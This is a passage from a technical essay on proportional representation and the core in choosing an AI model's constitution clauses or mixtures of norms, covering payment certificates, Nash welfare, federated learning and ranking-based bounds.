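2. Nobody pays more for any single clause than they keep in reserve.
3. For each clause left off the slate, the reserves of its supporters add up to less than q.
4. For each clause on the slate, the payments add up to at most q.

In the earlier example, 100 stakeholders form groups of 60, 30 and 10, with six, three and one places on the slate. If everyone divides their unit equally among their approved clauses on the slate and their reserve, a member of the largest group gives 1/7 to each of six clauses and keeps 1/7.

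| Group | Places | Each payment, and the reserve | Total paid for each clause on the slate | Total reserves behind each omitted clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 stakeholders | 6 | 1/7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 30 stakeholders | 3 | 1/4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 stakeholders | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |

Every total is below the quota of 10, so the slate passes. A slate divided eight, one and one fails because each of the 30 would have only one clause to pay for, and could spend at most half a unit on it without paying more than they keep. Together they would have at least 15 units left to put towards any one of their omitted clauses, which is more than the quota.

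Payments like these prove that a slate is in the core. Suppose a group S proposes T instead. For each clause in T that is already on the slate, let members pay what they pay now. For each new clause that they approve, let them pay an amount equal to their whole reserve r. If the proposal drops d of a member's approved clauses, it must add at least d + 1 others, or the member would not gain. None of the dropped clauses cost the member more than r, and each new one costs exactly r. The member was spending 1 − r, so the new bill is at least

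1 − r − dr + (d + 1)r = 1.

The group's bills for T therefore total at least |S|. Each clause in T that is already on the slate collects at most q, and each new one collects less than q, so the bills total less than q|T|. Therefore |S| < q|T|, so the group is too small to claim |T| places.

The conditions also show what the older rules lacked. Equal division on a slate chosen by PAV always meets the first three conditions, but it can exceed the cap on what a clause collects. In the example with 180 people, each member of the first two groups would pay 1/11 for every shared clause, so each of these clauses would collect 120/11 ≈ 10.9. If the slate instead contains all twelve of these groups' clauses and six of the third group's, each member pays 1/12 and a shared clause collects exactly 10, which is the cap. The third group's reserves behind each of its two omitted clauses come to about 8.6,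 so this slate meets the conditions. Equal Shares always stays within the cap, but it can leave people with nothing in reserve.

### How the proof finds the payments

It remains to show that some slate always has suitable payments. Becker and colleagues do this with a score called *harmonic entropy*, which is higher the more evenly a person divides their unit. A division into d equal parts, counting the reserve, scores

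1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1),

which is what PAV awards for d − 1 approved clauses. To score an uneven division, skim money off the largest parts into a new part until the new part is level with them. The score of the original division is the score of the new one minus the largest original part. If the new division is still uneven, the same step has to be repeated.

For example, suppose someone keeps 1/2 in reserve and puts 1/4 towards each of two clauses. Taking 1/4 from the reserve makes four equal parts, which score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. Subtracting 1/2 gives 1.33, compared with 1.5 for three equal parts.

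The *harmonic entropy rule* scores each slate by the highest total score that payments can reach while meeting the first, second and fourth conditions, then selects the slate with the highest total. For the groups of 60, 30 and 10, it produces the same split as PAV, which is six, three and one.

The winning slate must also meet the remaining condition, that the supporters of an omitted clause hold less than q in reserve. Suppose it did not, and that the supporters of some omitted clause held 10 units or more, with 100 stakeholders and ten places. Add that clause as an eleventh. Each supporter pays for it by skimming, which by the definition of the score adds exactly their reserve to their score. The total therefore rises by at least 10. (If the new clause would collect more than the cap, the supporters go only part of the way, and the total still rises by at least 10.)

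One of the eleven clauses must now be removed. First, people move their reserves into clauses they approve that are still below the cap. The whole electorate has only 100 units, so the clause that collects the least has at most 100/11 ≈ 9.1. That clause is removed, and its supporters keep the units they had put into it as their new reserve. The proof shows that this lowers the total score by no more than that number of units. The swap has therefore raised the score by at least 0.9, so the original slate cannot have been the winner.

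Finding the winner is NP-hard, but a slate that no single swap improves by 0.9 or more is enough for the argument. The swapping shortcut for PAV therefore works here too, and with 100 stakeholders and ten places it needs at most about 640 swaps. The rule's true winner is always *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other slate would help someone without hurting anyone, but the shortcut loses this guarantee. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee both Pareto optimality and even plain justified representation.

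### What an outside auditor could check

A computer can quickly find a slate in the core, but checking whether a given slate is in the core is coNP-complete. Munagala and colleagues show that the check stays hard even if each stakeholder approves at most six clauses and each clause has at most two supporters. They also measure a slate's distance from the core by how much every group's entitlement must shrink before no group can block the slate. Even estimating this distance to within a factor of about 1.37 is NP-hard. Their estimation method is fast, but its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of stakeholders or clauses, whichever is smaller.

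The four payment conditions are much easier to check. They are all linear, so a standard linear programme will either find suitable payments or show that none exist. The conditions certify a property that Becker and colleagues call *core+*, which rules out both ordinary blocking groups and fractional ones, in which people join with part of their weight and propose parts of clauses.

This test would suit an outside audit. A developer could publish the ballots, the slate and the payments, and a regulator or user could check the totals in a spreadsheet. People with identical ballots can all make the same payments, so the developer could publish the number of each kind of ballot instead of a record for every person. The test uses only the ballots and the result, so it would also work if staff had picked the slate themselves.

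Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because some slates in the core lack the payments. A failure therefore does not prove that any actual group could have done better. But a slate that passes always exists and a computer can find one quickly, so an auditor could fairly ask why the developer had not chosen one. The audit could not detect a biased sample of stakeholders or a list of candidate clauses that omitted some of their concerns.

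Nor does passing guarantee that a slate makes good use of its places. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, gives an example with 1,000 voters and 20 places. There are three sets of ten options, A, B and C:

| Voters | Approved options |
|---|---|
| 500 | A and B |
| 499 | A |
| 1 | A, B and C |

A slate of A and C is in the core, even though only one person approves anything in C and 501 people approve everything in B. The 499 already have every option they approve, and the one voter who approves C has 20 approved options, the most that any slate can contain. The 500 on their own can claim only ten places, and they already have ten approved options. The slate even passes the payment test. Each of the 500 can pay 1/11 for every option in A and keep 1/11, while the 499 pay nothing. The supporters of each option in B then have about 45.5 left between them,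 which is below the quota of 50.

The weakness is that the 500 appear to have used up their share on options that almost everyone wanted. Skowron therefore proposes a stricter test, strong EJR+, which counts A against the shares of all its supporters, not only the 500. Equal Shares always passes a version of this test that allows for one extra option. In the example it would elect all of A and five options from B, leaving five places to fill.

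If a constitution has many near-unanimous clauses, a developer that relied on the core alone could fill the rest with clauses that hardly anyone asked for and still pass the audit. Also requiring Pareto optimality would rule out this particular slate, because replacing C with B helps 500 people and hurts nobody.

### When clauses are worth different amounts

The existence theorem assumes that each person places equal value on every clause they approve, and that this value does not depend on what else is on the slate. It also does not account for opposition to clauses or contradictions between them.

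Once people value clauses unequally, the core can be empty. Peters and colleagues give an example with six voters and three places, which can be restated for 60 stakeholders and a quota of 20. Thirty of them care only about three clauses on medical questions, M1, M2 and M3, and value them as follows:

| Group | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

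The other 30 care only about three clauses on politics, and their values follow the same pattern. With three places, at least one topic gets no more than one clause. Suppose that topic is medicine and the clause is M1. The second and third groups would both prefer M3, and together they are just large enough to claim a place for it. If the slate has M3 instead, the first and second groups prefer M2, and if it has M2, the first and third prefer M1. If it has no medical clause, two groups can object even more easily. Therefore, every slate has a group that blocks it.

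The example depends on a cycle of preferences, which approval ballots cannot express because they do not rank the approved clauses. Cycles are also impossible when the options have a natural order, such as from strict to permissive, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) prove in *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* that the core is never empty for such rankings. Preferences about a rule on dangerous chemicals might fit this pattern, but preferences about how to talk to someone in distress might not, because that question has several dimensions.

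Even with approval ballots, the core can be empty if an option's value depends on its cost. Maly (2023), in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty*, shows this with three people and a budget of 15. Each pair of people has a joint project that costs 8, and each person also has two projects of their own, costing 5 and 2. People value each project they approve at its cost.

If the city builds no joint project, each person has at most 7. Any two of them would then block, because they are entitled to 10, enough for a joint project worth 8 to each. The budget covers only one joint project, so suppose persons 1 and 2 get theirs. Person 3 must then get the project costing 5, since a third of the budget would pay for it. That leaves 2, enough for one small project, so at least one of persons 1 and 2 goes without theirs. Suppose it is person 1, who then has 8, while person 3 has at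 most 7. Persons 1 and 3 are entitled to 10 between them, which buys their joint project and person 1's small one. Person 1 would then have 10 and person 3 would have 8, so they block. A constitution with a limit on words instead of clauses could have the same problem if people cared more about longer, more detailed clauses.

### How close to the core a slate can come

*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the existence theorem, extended the theorem's method to unequal values and costs. Skowron first scales each person's values so that no option is worth more than 1. There is then always an affordable selection for which no group can use its share to give every member a gain of at least 1. In the cyclic example, the scaled values are 1, 1/2 and 0. Each member of a group that wants to replace M1 with M3 would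 gain only 1/2, so their objection no longer counts.

When each approval is valued at 1, every gain is a whole number, so a gain of less than 1 is no gain. The result then gives the exact core, even if costs differ. This answers a question Maly left open: whether the core can be empty when projects have different costs but every approved project counts the same.

An allowance of one unit matters little to a large group, since someone who already has six units of value loses relatively little by forgoing a seventh, but it can leave a small group with nothing. Suppose ten people can claim one place. Each has a different favourite clause worth 1, and they all value another clause at 0.9. A slate with nothing for them would still satisfy the guarantee. Skowron's paper on strong EJR+ uses a tighter allowance, which never exceeds the value of a new clause that the group itself proposes. These ten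 could object under that rule. The paper also gives a version of core+ for unequal values that a linear programme can check, but it does not prove that a slate meeting this version always exists.

These results still assume that the values of separate clauses add up, but often they will not. A second clause about brevity, for example, may add little to the first because of diminishing returns. *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) shows that, for slates with a fixed number of places, a search by repeated swaps still gets within a factor of two, meaning that no group can use its share to much more than double every member's utility, with a further allowance of one unit. *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing* (2021), by Munagala, Shen and colleagues, gives a factor of 67.37 when clauses also differ in cost. It also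 proves that diminishing returns make some such factor unavoidable, although its example shows only that the factor must exceed 1.015.

Clauses can also depend on one another. Some people might value a clause that permits detailed information about drug doses only if another clause tells the model to ask about their other medicines. Munagala and colleagues prove that no factor of this kind, however large, is possible when the only restriction on preferences is that extra clauses never make anyone worse off.

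The alternative is to require a blocking group to be larger than its quota. If each place requires 32 times the usual quota, there is always a slate that no group can block, even when clauses depend on one another. Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025) note in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* that the same method gives a factor of 16 for approval ballots, which they lowered to about 3.65. The exact theorem has since made approximation unnecessary for approval ballots. Becker and colleagues also mention a recent proof that a rule of Phragmén's comes within a factor of 2. Beyond approval ballots, the factor of 32 is of little use for a short document. On a slate of ten clauses, a group would have to be 3.2 times the size of the electorate to claim even one place, so every possible slate satisfies the guarantee.

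## Proportional fairness when influence can be divided

Much of the trouble with slates comes from rounding. If it takes ten people out of 100 to claim a clause, a group of nine has no claim, because a clause cannot be divided. In a mixture, those nine people can have 9 per cent of the mixture. Unequal values can also leave the core empty for slates, but not for mixtures.

### Scoring a mixture

Let x(a) be the share of option a in a mixture x. A stakeholder's utility for the mixture is the weighted average of their utilities for the options:

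u_i(x) = Σ x(a) · u_i(a).

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, adapt a measure called *proportional fairness* from research on communication networks. With n stakeholders, the score of x is

PF(x) = max over options a of (1/n) Σ u_i(a)/u_i(x).

Each fraction is the factor by which person i's utility would change if option a replaced the whole mixture. The score is the highest average factor for any option. Comparing x with other mixtures gives the same score, because a mixture's average factor lies between those of its options. The lowest possible score is 1, because comparing x with itself gives an average factor of 1. If x gives someone zero utility and some option would give them more, the score is infinite.

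Suppose the groups of 60, 30 and 10 disagree about a single norm, such as how many warnings belong in an answer about money. Each group values its own option at 1 and the other two at 0. If each option gets a third of the occasions, everyone has a utility of 1/3. Switching entirely to the largest group's option would triple the utility of 60 people and reduce everyone else's to 0, for an average factor of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average factors for the three options are 0.6/0.6, 0.3/0.3 and 0.1/0.1, so the score is 1. No other division achieves this score.

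### Nash welfare and the core

*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, so maximising it means maximising their product. The mixture that does so always has a score of 1. To see why, take the mixture x with the highest Nash welfare and start shifting a small share from it to some option a. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, and at the start of the shift this sum changes at the rate

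Σ (u_i(a) − u_i(x))/u_i(x) = Σ u_i(a)/u_i(x) − n.

The rate cannot be positive, because the shift would then increase Nash welfare. So for every option a, the factors add up to at most n and average at most 1. The converse is also true. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so if no alternative has an average factor above 1, none has higher Nash welfare.

A score of 1 also puts a mixture in the core. For mixtures, a group S blocks x if there is another mixture y for which

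(|S|/n) · u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. A group of 30, for example, could impose y on 30 per cent of occasions, get nothing from the rest, and still do no worse than under x. If such a group existed, each member's factor u_i(y)/u_i(x) would be at least n/|S|, and one would be higher. The members' factors alone would then add up to more than n, so the average over all stakeholders would exceed 1, which a score of 1 rules out.

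This standard is stricter than the core for slates, because an objection counts even if only one member gains. Some elections have no slate that meets it, but there is always a mixture that does. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) reaches the core through an imaginary market in which each person faces their own prices for public projects, set so that everyone wants the same budget. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) shows that the mixture with the highest Nash welfare is an equilibrium of this market. It also shows that a mixture with nearly the highest Nash welfare scores close to 1, so a developer's software could stop once it finds a good approximation.

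The result is also easy to explain to the people concerned. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) shows that the mixture results when each person controls an equal share and divides it among the options in proportion to the utility they get from each, so none of it goes to options they consider worthless. Repeating this division, with everyone responding to the latest mixture, leads to the maximum. In the example, one step changes equal thirds to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

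With approval ballots, the measure gives groups more than extended justified representation does. Suppose everyone in a group S approves option a, so each member values it at 1. A score of 1 means that Σ 1/u_i(x) over the group is at most n, so the group's average utility is at least |S|/n. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call this *average fair share*. If 30 people out of 100 agree on one option, they get an option they approve at least 30 per cent of the time on average, whereas on a slate the group's average can fall below its proportional share.

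### Rescaling and the zero point

Multiplying one person's utilities by 100 doesn't change which mixture is proportionally fair. The top and bottom of that person's fraction grow by the same factor, and so does the product of utilities for every mixture. So nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more about everything, as they could if the developer added up utilities. The method also doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel.

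Adding a constant does matter. Suppose the group of 10 values its own option at 1 and the other two at 0.5 instead of 0. Its members would still rank all possible mixtures in the same order, since they still want the largest possible share for their own option. But the mixture with the highest Nash welfare now gives the 60 two thirds, the 30 one third and the 10 nothing, because the 10 already get half of their maximum value without any share. A group's share therefore depends on what its members count as zero. For a city budget, zero can mean that the money goes to nothing a resident wants. The meaning of zero is less clear for a chatbot, since people may find an answer in the wrong style almost as useful as one in the right style.

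### Adding a compromise

Now suppose someone drafts a fourth option, such as a short warning only when the sums are large, and everyone gives it the same value. The groups otherwise value only their own options, as before. The division with a score of 1 depends on how good the compromise is:

| Value of the compromise | Compromise | Option of the 60 | Option of the 30 | Option of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
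| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone values the compromise at 0.7, it is used on every occasion. Replacing it with the largest group's option would multiply people's utilities by an average factor of only 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. At a value of 0.5, the average factor would be 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the 60 have a valid objection, and their option is used on a fifth of the occasions. The 60 then have a utility of 0.6, the same as before the compromise was proposed, while the 30 rise from 0.3 to 0.4 and the 10 from 0.1 to 0.4. The compromise is used on every occasion once its value reaches 0.6, the largest group's share of the population.

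Picking a stakeholder at random and following their favourite also gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when there is no compromise. But the compromise is nobody's favourite, so this method never chooses it, even if everyone values it at 0.7 or 0.99. At 0.7, the random choice scores 2.1, and all 100 people would be better off with the compromise.

The disadvantage of rewarding compromise is that people can gain by denying that they like it. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.7 to everyone, but the 60 all report that it is worth nothing. Their own option then gets 60 per cent of the occasions and the compromise 33 per cent. Their true utility rises from 0.7 to about 0.83, while that of the 30 falls to 0.3 and that of the 10 to 0.23. Even if only one of the 60 lies, about 5.6 per cent of occasions can shift to the group's option, more than five times an equal individual share. Brandl and colleagues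 point out that Nash welfare shares this weakness with every rule that leaves no room for an improvement everyone would accept, unless the rule makes one person a dictator.

*Fair mixing* describes an alternative for approval ballots that gives people no reason to lie. Each person's share goes to whichever of their approved options has the most supporters overall. If everyone approves the compromise, it gets everything. Like-minded groups still get influence in proportion to their size, but sometimes a different mixture would be better for some people and worse for nobody. In a consultation with thousands of people who know little about one another's views, the risk of manipulation is probably modest. It would be greater if organised groups took part and the developer published the rule in advance.

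### Mixtures in a deployed model

A language model could follow a mixture of norms by choosing one at random for each conversation, using one norm in 60 per cent of conversations and another in the rest. But asking it to do so may not work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may be able to state the right percentages without producing answers in those proportions. Software outside the model could instead choose the norm at random in those proportions and add it to the model's instructions.

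The developer could also balance different decisions against one another, as Peters proposed for emojis. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) explains the guarantees that Chandak, Goel and Peters studied for such sequences. If a group makes up a fraction α of the voters and agrees in β rounds, some member of it should approve the winner in at least αβ rounds, rounded down. Proportional Approval Voting achieves this if all the questions are known from the start. A deployed model has to answer each question before it sees the next. For that setting, the researchers used a method of Phragmén's and could prove only a weaker guarantee, which lets a different member be satisfied each time.

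The three researchers also tested the idea on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Individuals had given only about 14 answers each, so the researchers treated each country as a single voter with about 200 comparisons. They trained one pooled model on equal numbers of answers from every country. They also trained a separate model for each country and combined these models' choices using proportional rules. The pooled model behaved much like majority voting. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally, with only slightly lower average satisfaction. Standard reward models also pool everyone's comparisons, so this suggests that they will tend to favour majorities too, although countries differ from groups of like-minded people.

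Balancing across occasions requires a record of who has lost so far. A chatbot holds millions of separate conversations, and someone who asks one question about money sees only one answer. That person may not care that the kind of answer they would have preferred went to other users.

### Averaging the weights behind decisions

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a fixed rule that needs neither chance nor memory. Their rules rank items, such as candidate answers, by a weighted sum of features. One person might put a high weight on caution and a low one on brevity, while another does the reverse. They seek a single set of weights under which, in the long run, each type of voter that makes up a fraction α of the population agrees with at least a fraction α of the pairwise comparisons.

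Averaging everyone's weights does not give people proportional influence. If 60 per cent want more caution and 40 per cent want exactly the opposite, the average points the same way as the majority's weights. Only the direction affects the ranking, so the majority wins every comparison.

If each set of weights is treated as a direction, the *angular mean* is the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to all of them, counting each type by its size. For the two opposed groups, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. When the items vary equally in every direction, two sets of weights at an angle of d degrees agree on a fraction 1 − d/180 of comparisons. The majority therefore agrees with the angular mean on 60 per cent of comparisons and the minority on 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angle to a type with share α is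 never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees, so under the same condition each type agrees with the angular mean on at least a fraction α of comparisons.

The example also shows how the rule does this without randomness. If caution is the only feature either group cares about, the angular mean puts a weight of about 0.31 on caution and 0.95 on some other feature, such as length. The model would then rank answers mostly by a feature that neither group cares about. Because length is unrelated to caution, it works like a coin toss that always gives the same result for the same answers. But a user who asked why the model chose a particular answer would get the strange explanation that it was mostly because of length.

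Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on data about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donation. People's weights were so similar that every rule gave each person many times their small individual share. The researchers then kept only the two features on which people differed most. Under the ordinary average, the worst-off person in the kidney data got 0.3 of their share, while the angular mean gave everyone in all three datasets at least 1.9 times theirs. A rule that rebalances each batch of items separately did far better, giving between 5.7 and 76 times their share. The guarantee applies to types of voters with identical weights. People whose weights differ slightly count as separate types, each with only a small share, so the theorem does not guarantee proportional influence to a large group whose members have similar but not identical weights.

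### Norms that need to hold every time

Aziz and colleagues recommend mixtures for frequent decisions with low stakes, such as scheduling club meetings, and consider a single outcome best for rare decisions with high stakes. A chatbot's rule on giving instructions about dangerous chemicals fits neither category, because the decisions are frequent and the stakes are high. Proportional fairness is particularly awkward here because, if ten people in 100 value only a norm that permits such instructions, that norm must get a share of the mixture. Leaving those ten people with nothing would make the score infinite.

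One reply is that proportional fairness doesn't always require a mixture. When everyone values the compromise at 0.7, the model follows the compromise all the time. Rules that range from strict to permissive often have workable middle versions, so such cases may be fairly common. The reply doesn't apply when a group accepts only its own option, as with the ten who want the instructions.

The developer could therefore settle safety norms separately and divide influence only over the rest. This is the most plausible reply for dangerous chemicals, and it fits how companies already distinguish hard rules from adjustable defaults. But somebody must decide which norms count as safety norms, and a group that loses that decision has no proportional claim to influence over those norms. A company could deny proportional influence to almost any unpopular minority view by calling it unsafe.

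People may also want a model to be predictable, even on harmless matters. The proof that the Nash maximiser is in the core assumes that a norm followed 60 per cent of the time is worth 60 per cent of its full value. Suppose it is worth only 36 per cent, because users cannot rely on it, and that a norm followed 40 per cent of the time is worth 16 per cent. Two groups of 60 and 40 would then both prefer a single draw that fixed the norm permanently, with a 60 per cent chance for the larger group's choice. Their expected utilities would be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.36 and 0.16. But after the draw, the losing group would get nothing, much as a minority does under majority rule.

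Dividing influence by topic avoids some of this. The model could consistently follow one group's norm on medical questions and another's on humour. But the shares would no longer be exact, and people who care only about medicine would get little from having their norm followed on humour.

### Training one model for several parties

Another approach is to train a single model whose behaviour balances the groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the core to *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. A participant's utility is a constant M minus the model's average error on that participant's data. A model is *core-stable* if no group S can block it with another model, where the blocking condition is the one for mixtures with models in place of x and y.

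The CoreFed training method maximises the product of the participants' utilities. At every step it collects the changes that would reduce each participant's error and divides each contribution by that participant's current utility, so a participant with half the utility of another counts twice as much. In a test with three participants and a network that classified photographs, standard averaging gave utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. CoreFed gave 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32, so the worst-served participant gained a great deal and the other two lost little.

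A developer could weight feedback from groups of stakeholders in the same way, but the theory offers less support for large models. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that CoreFed finds a core-stable model when the model type is simple, such as logistic regression. For neural networks, they prove only that no group could do much better by switching to a model with similar parameters. The experiments compare CoreFed with standard averaging, not with every model a group might prefer.

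The choice of M matters here as well, because it sets the zero point of the utilities. A third of the participants can block a model only if another model would at least triple their utilities. If M is far larger than any possible error, all utilities are close to M and none can triple, so no group smaller than the whole can block. The participants in these experiments also had compatible aims, since a better network can classify everybody's photographs correctly. People who disagree about whether an AI's answer should include a warning have incompatible aims, because the same answer cannot both include and omit it.

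### Shares of decisions instead of utility

Proportional fairness lets a good second choice make up for never getting a first choice. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that this neglects people's equal right to a say. They define a person's *decision share* as the total probability that a mixture gives to that person's favourite options. A mixture is in the *procedural core* if no group could use its proportional share of the probability to increase one member's decision share without reducing any other member's.

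The mixture with the highest Nash welfare can fail this test. Suppose one person values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while a second person values A at 0 and B at 1. If B has share p, the product of their utilities is p − 0.01p², which is highest when p = 1. The first person then has a utility of 0.99 but a decision share of zero, and could raise that share to 0.5 by putting half the probability on A. The procedural core requires an even split, which raises the first person's utility by 0.005 and cuts the second person's by 0.5.

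When everyone has a single favourite, the procedural core gives the same shares as picking a stakeholder at random. It therefore gives no share to the compromise worth 0.7 to everybody, although all 100 people would prefer it. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of equal representation. They cite research on people's attachment to fair procedures, including the case of a woman who was angry that a judge had dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her argument. However, following someone's favourite norm on 1 per cent of occasions does not mean that anyone has listened to their argument.

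The losses may usually be small. In 7,776 simulated cases, Caiata and colleagues found that their procedurally fair mixtures achieved 97 per cent of the highest possible total utility on average. The mixtures with the highest Nash welfare achieved nearly all of it, but scored only 0.82 out of 1 on equal decision shares. These cases had at most ten options, but a norm can have many more versions. A person's decision share counts only the version they like best, so if 100 people each slightly prefer their own draft, the procedural core gives every draft 1 per cent of the mixture, even if they all value one draft at 0.99 or more.

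## What is lost when only rankings are known

To maximise Nash welfare, a developer has to know how much each stakeholder values every option relative to the others, but rankings give only the order. The developer must then choose one mixture for all the utilities consistent with the rankings, and sometimes no mixture is in the core for all of them.

Ebadian and colleagues show this with three people and three options:

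| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B |

Suppose first that each person values only their favourite, which is A for persons 1 and 3 and B for person 2. The only mixture in the core gives A two thirds and B one third. If A had less, persons 1 and 3 could claim their two thirds and put it all on A, and if B had less, person 2 could object in the same way. Now suppose that person 2 values all three options equally. The rankings can stay the same, since person 2 has to list tied options in some order. But all three people can now propose A on every occasion, which helps persons 1 and 3 and leaves person 2 no worse off. The mixture from the first case is therefore no longer in the core, so no rule that uses rankings alone can guarantee a mixture in the core.

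The failure here is narrow. If person 2 liked B even slightly more than A, the proposal would hurt them and the objection would collapse. The *universal approximate core* makes an allowance for such cases. A mixture x is in the universal α-core if, for every set of utilities consistent with the rankings, there is no group S and mixture y for which

(|S|/n) · u_i(y) ≥ α · u_i(x) for every i in S,

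with a strict inequality for at least one member. Setting α = 1 gives the exact core. With α = 2, a group of 30 people out of 100 can object only if another mixture would multiply their utilities by about 6.7, instead of 3.3. The mixture of two thirds and one third passes for every α above 1, however close. With many options, though, the allowance has to be much larger.

### The worst case for a given mixture

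If a mixture's proportional fairness score is at most α for all consistent utilities, the mixture is also in the universal α-core, so it is enough to bound the score. Take one person i and one option a. Let h_i(a) be the set of options that i ranks at least as high as a, including a itself, and let x(h_i(a)) be their combined share of the mixture. Each of these options is worth at least u_i(a) to person i, so

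u_i(x) ≥ x(h_i(a)) · u_i(a).

Switching entirely to a can therefore multiply i's utility by at most 1/x(h_i(a)). The increase is exactly this large if i values every option down to a at 1 and the rest at 0. One person's utilities put no limits on another's, so all these worst cases can occur together, and the worst possible score is

max over options a of (1/n) Σ 1/x(h_i(a)).

This formula contains no utilities, so a developer can calculate it from the ballots. For the three people above, it gives:

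| Shares of A, B and C | Average factor for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.586, 0.414, 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The first mixture does badly if person 2 cares only about B while the other two like B as much as anything else. The second mixture guards against this by giving B a larger share. Its score of 1.47 is the lowest that any mixture can guarantee for these rankings.

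The same hedging matters for a question with two answers. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, shares of 60 and 40 per cent have a worst-case score of 1.6. The best shares, about 55 and 45 per cent, lower this to 1.49. The majority gives up five percentage points to protect the minority in case the 60 hardly care which answer is chosen. A developer who wants only to satisfy the core has little reason to make this change, because the 60–40 split fails the core only if some people are exactly indifferent.

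### A bound that grows with the logarithm

For any rankings of m options, some mixture has a worst-case score of at most 2(1 + ln 2m). Ebadian and colleagues prove this by treating the choice as a game. The developer picks a mixture, and an opponent who wants a high score picks the option a to compare it with. The worst-case score is convex, meaning that a blend of two mixtures never scores worse than the average of their scores. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that the developer does as well by moving first as by moving second, if the opponent may choose at random. So it is enough to find a good reply to an opponent who has already announced the probability z(a) of picking each option.

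A good enough reply is to copy the opponent half the time and choose uniformly at random otherwise, so that

x(a) = z(a)/2 + 1/(2m).

Take any one person, number the options in that person's order of preference, and let T_j be the combined share of the first j options, with T_0 = 0. Because z(a_j) is less than 2x(a_j), the person's expected factor is less than

2 Σ (T_j − T_{j−1})/T_j.

The first term of the sum is 1. Each later term is at most ln T_j − ln T_{j−1}, and since T_m = 1, these differences add up to −ln T_1. T_1 is the top option's share, which is at least 1/(2m), so the sum is at most 1 + ln 2m. This bound holds for every person, so it also holds for the average.

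The argument proves that a good mixture exists but does not show how to find one. However, because the worst-case score is convex, standard optimisation software can find the best mixture for a given set of rankings in reasonable time.

### Why the bound has to grow

Some growth is unavoidable, as shown by a lower-bound construction structured like a knockout tournament. In a small version, eight people rank fifteen options. Each person has a different favourite, each of the four pairs shares a second choice, each half of the group shares a third, and all eight share a fourth.

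| Place in the ranking | Options in that place | People who share each option | Utility everyone could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2nd | 4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3rd | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4th | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Suppose everybody values their first few options at 1 and the rest at 0, but the developer doesn't know how many options people value. If people like only their favourites, an equal division among the eight favourites gives everyone 1/8. If they like their first four options, the shared fourth choice gives everyone 1. Whatever the developer gives to the shared option is wasted in the first case, and most of what it gives to the favourites is wasted in the second. The best hedge is to give 40 per cent to the favourites and 20 per cent to each of the second, third and fourth places in the rankings. Everyone then gets 1/2.5 of the utility in the last column, whichever case is true.

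Each extra place in this pattern doubles the number of people, roughly doubles the number of options, and adds 1/2 to the factor. Every rule therefore has a worst-case score of at least half of log₂ m, and the same bound applies to the loss of Nash welfare.

For the core, the lower bound is an eighth of log₂ m. With k places in the pattern, there is always some case where people get on average less than 2/k of what they could have had. At least half of them then get less than 4/k. That half could claim half of all occasions and get at least k/8 times as much as before. With 256 options or fewer, this bound is at most 1, so it adds nothing to the three-person example.

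### What this means for a group of ten per cent

For 1,000 possible versions of a norm, the upper bound is about 17. Under the exact core, ten people out of 100 can object if another mixture would make each of them better off by a factor of more than ten. An allowance of 17 raises that factor to about 170. If all ten value only the same version, they are guaranteed it on about 0.6 per cent of occasions instead of 10 per cent.

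The options could also be entire documents. If a document can contain any selection from 50 clauses, there are 2⁵⁰ possible documents, about a quadrillion. The upper bound is then about 73, which would guarantee the same ten people about 0.14 per cent of occasions. The lower bound for the core is 6.25, and a loss of that size would leave them with 1.6 per cent. If people may rank the documents in any order, the best possible factor is therefore between 6.25 and about 73.

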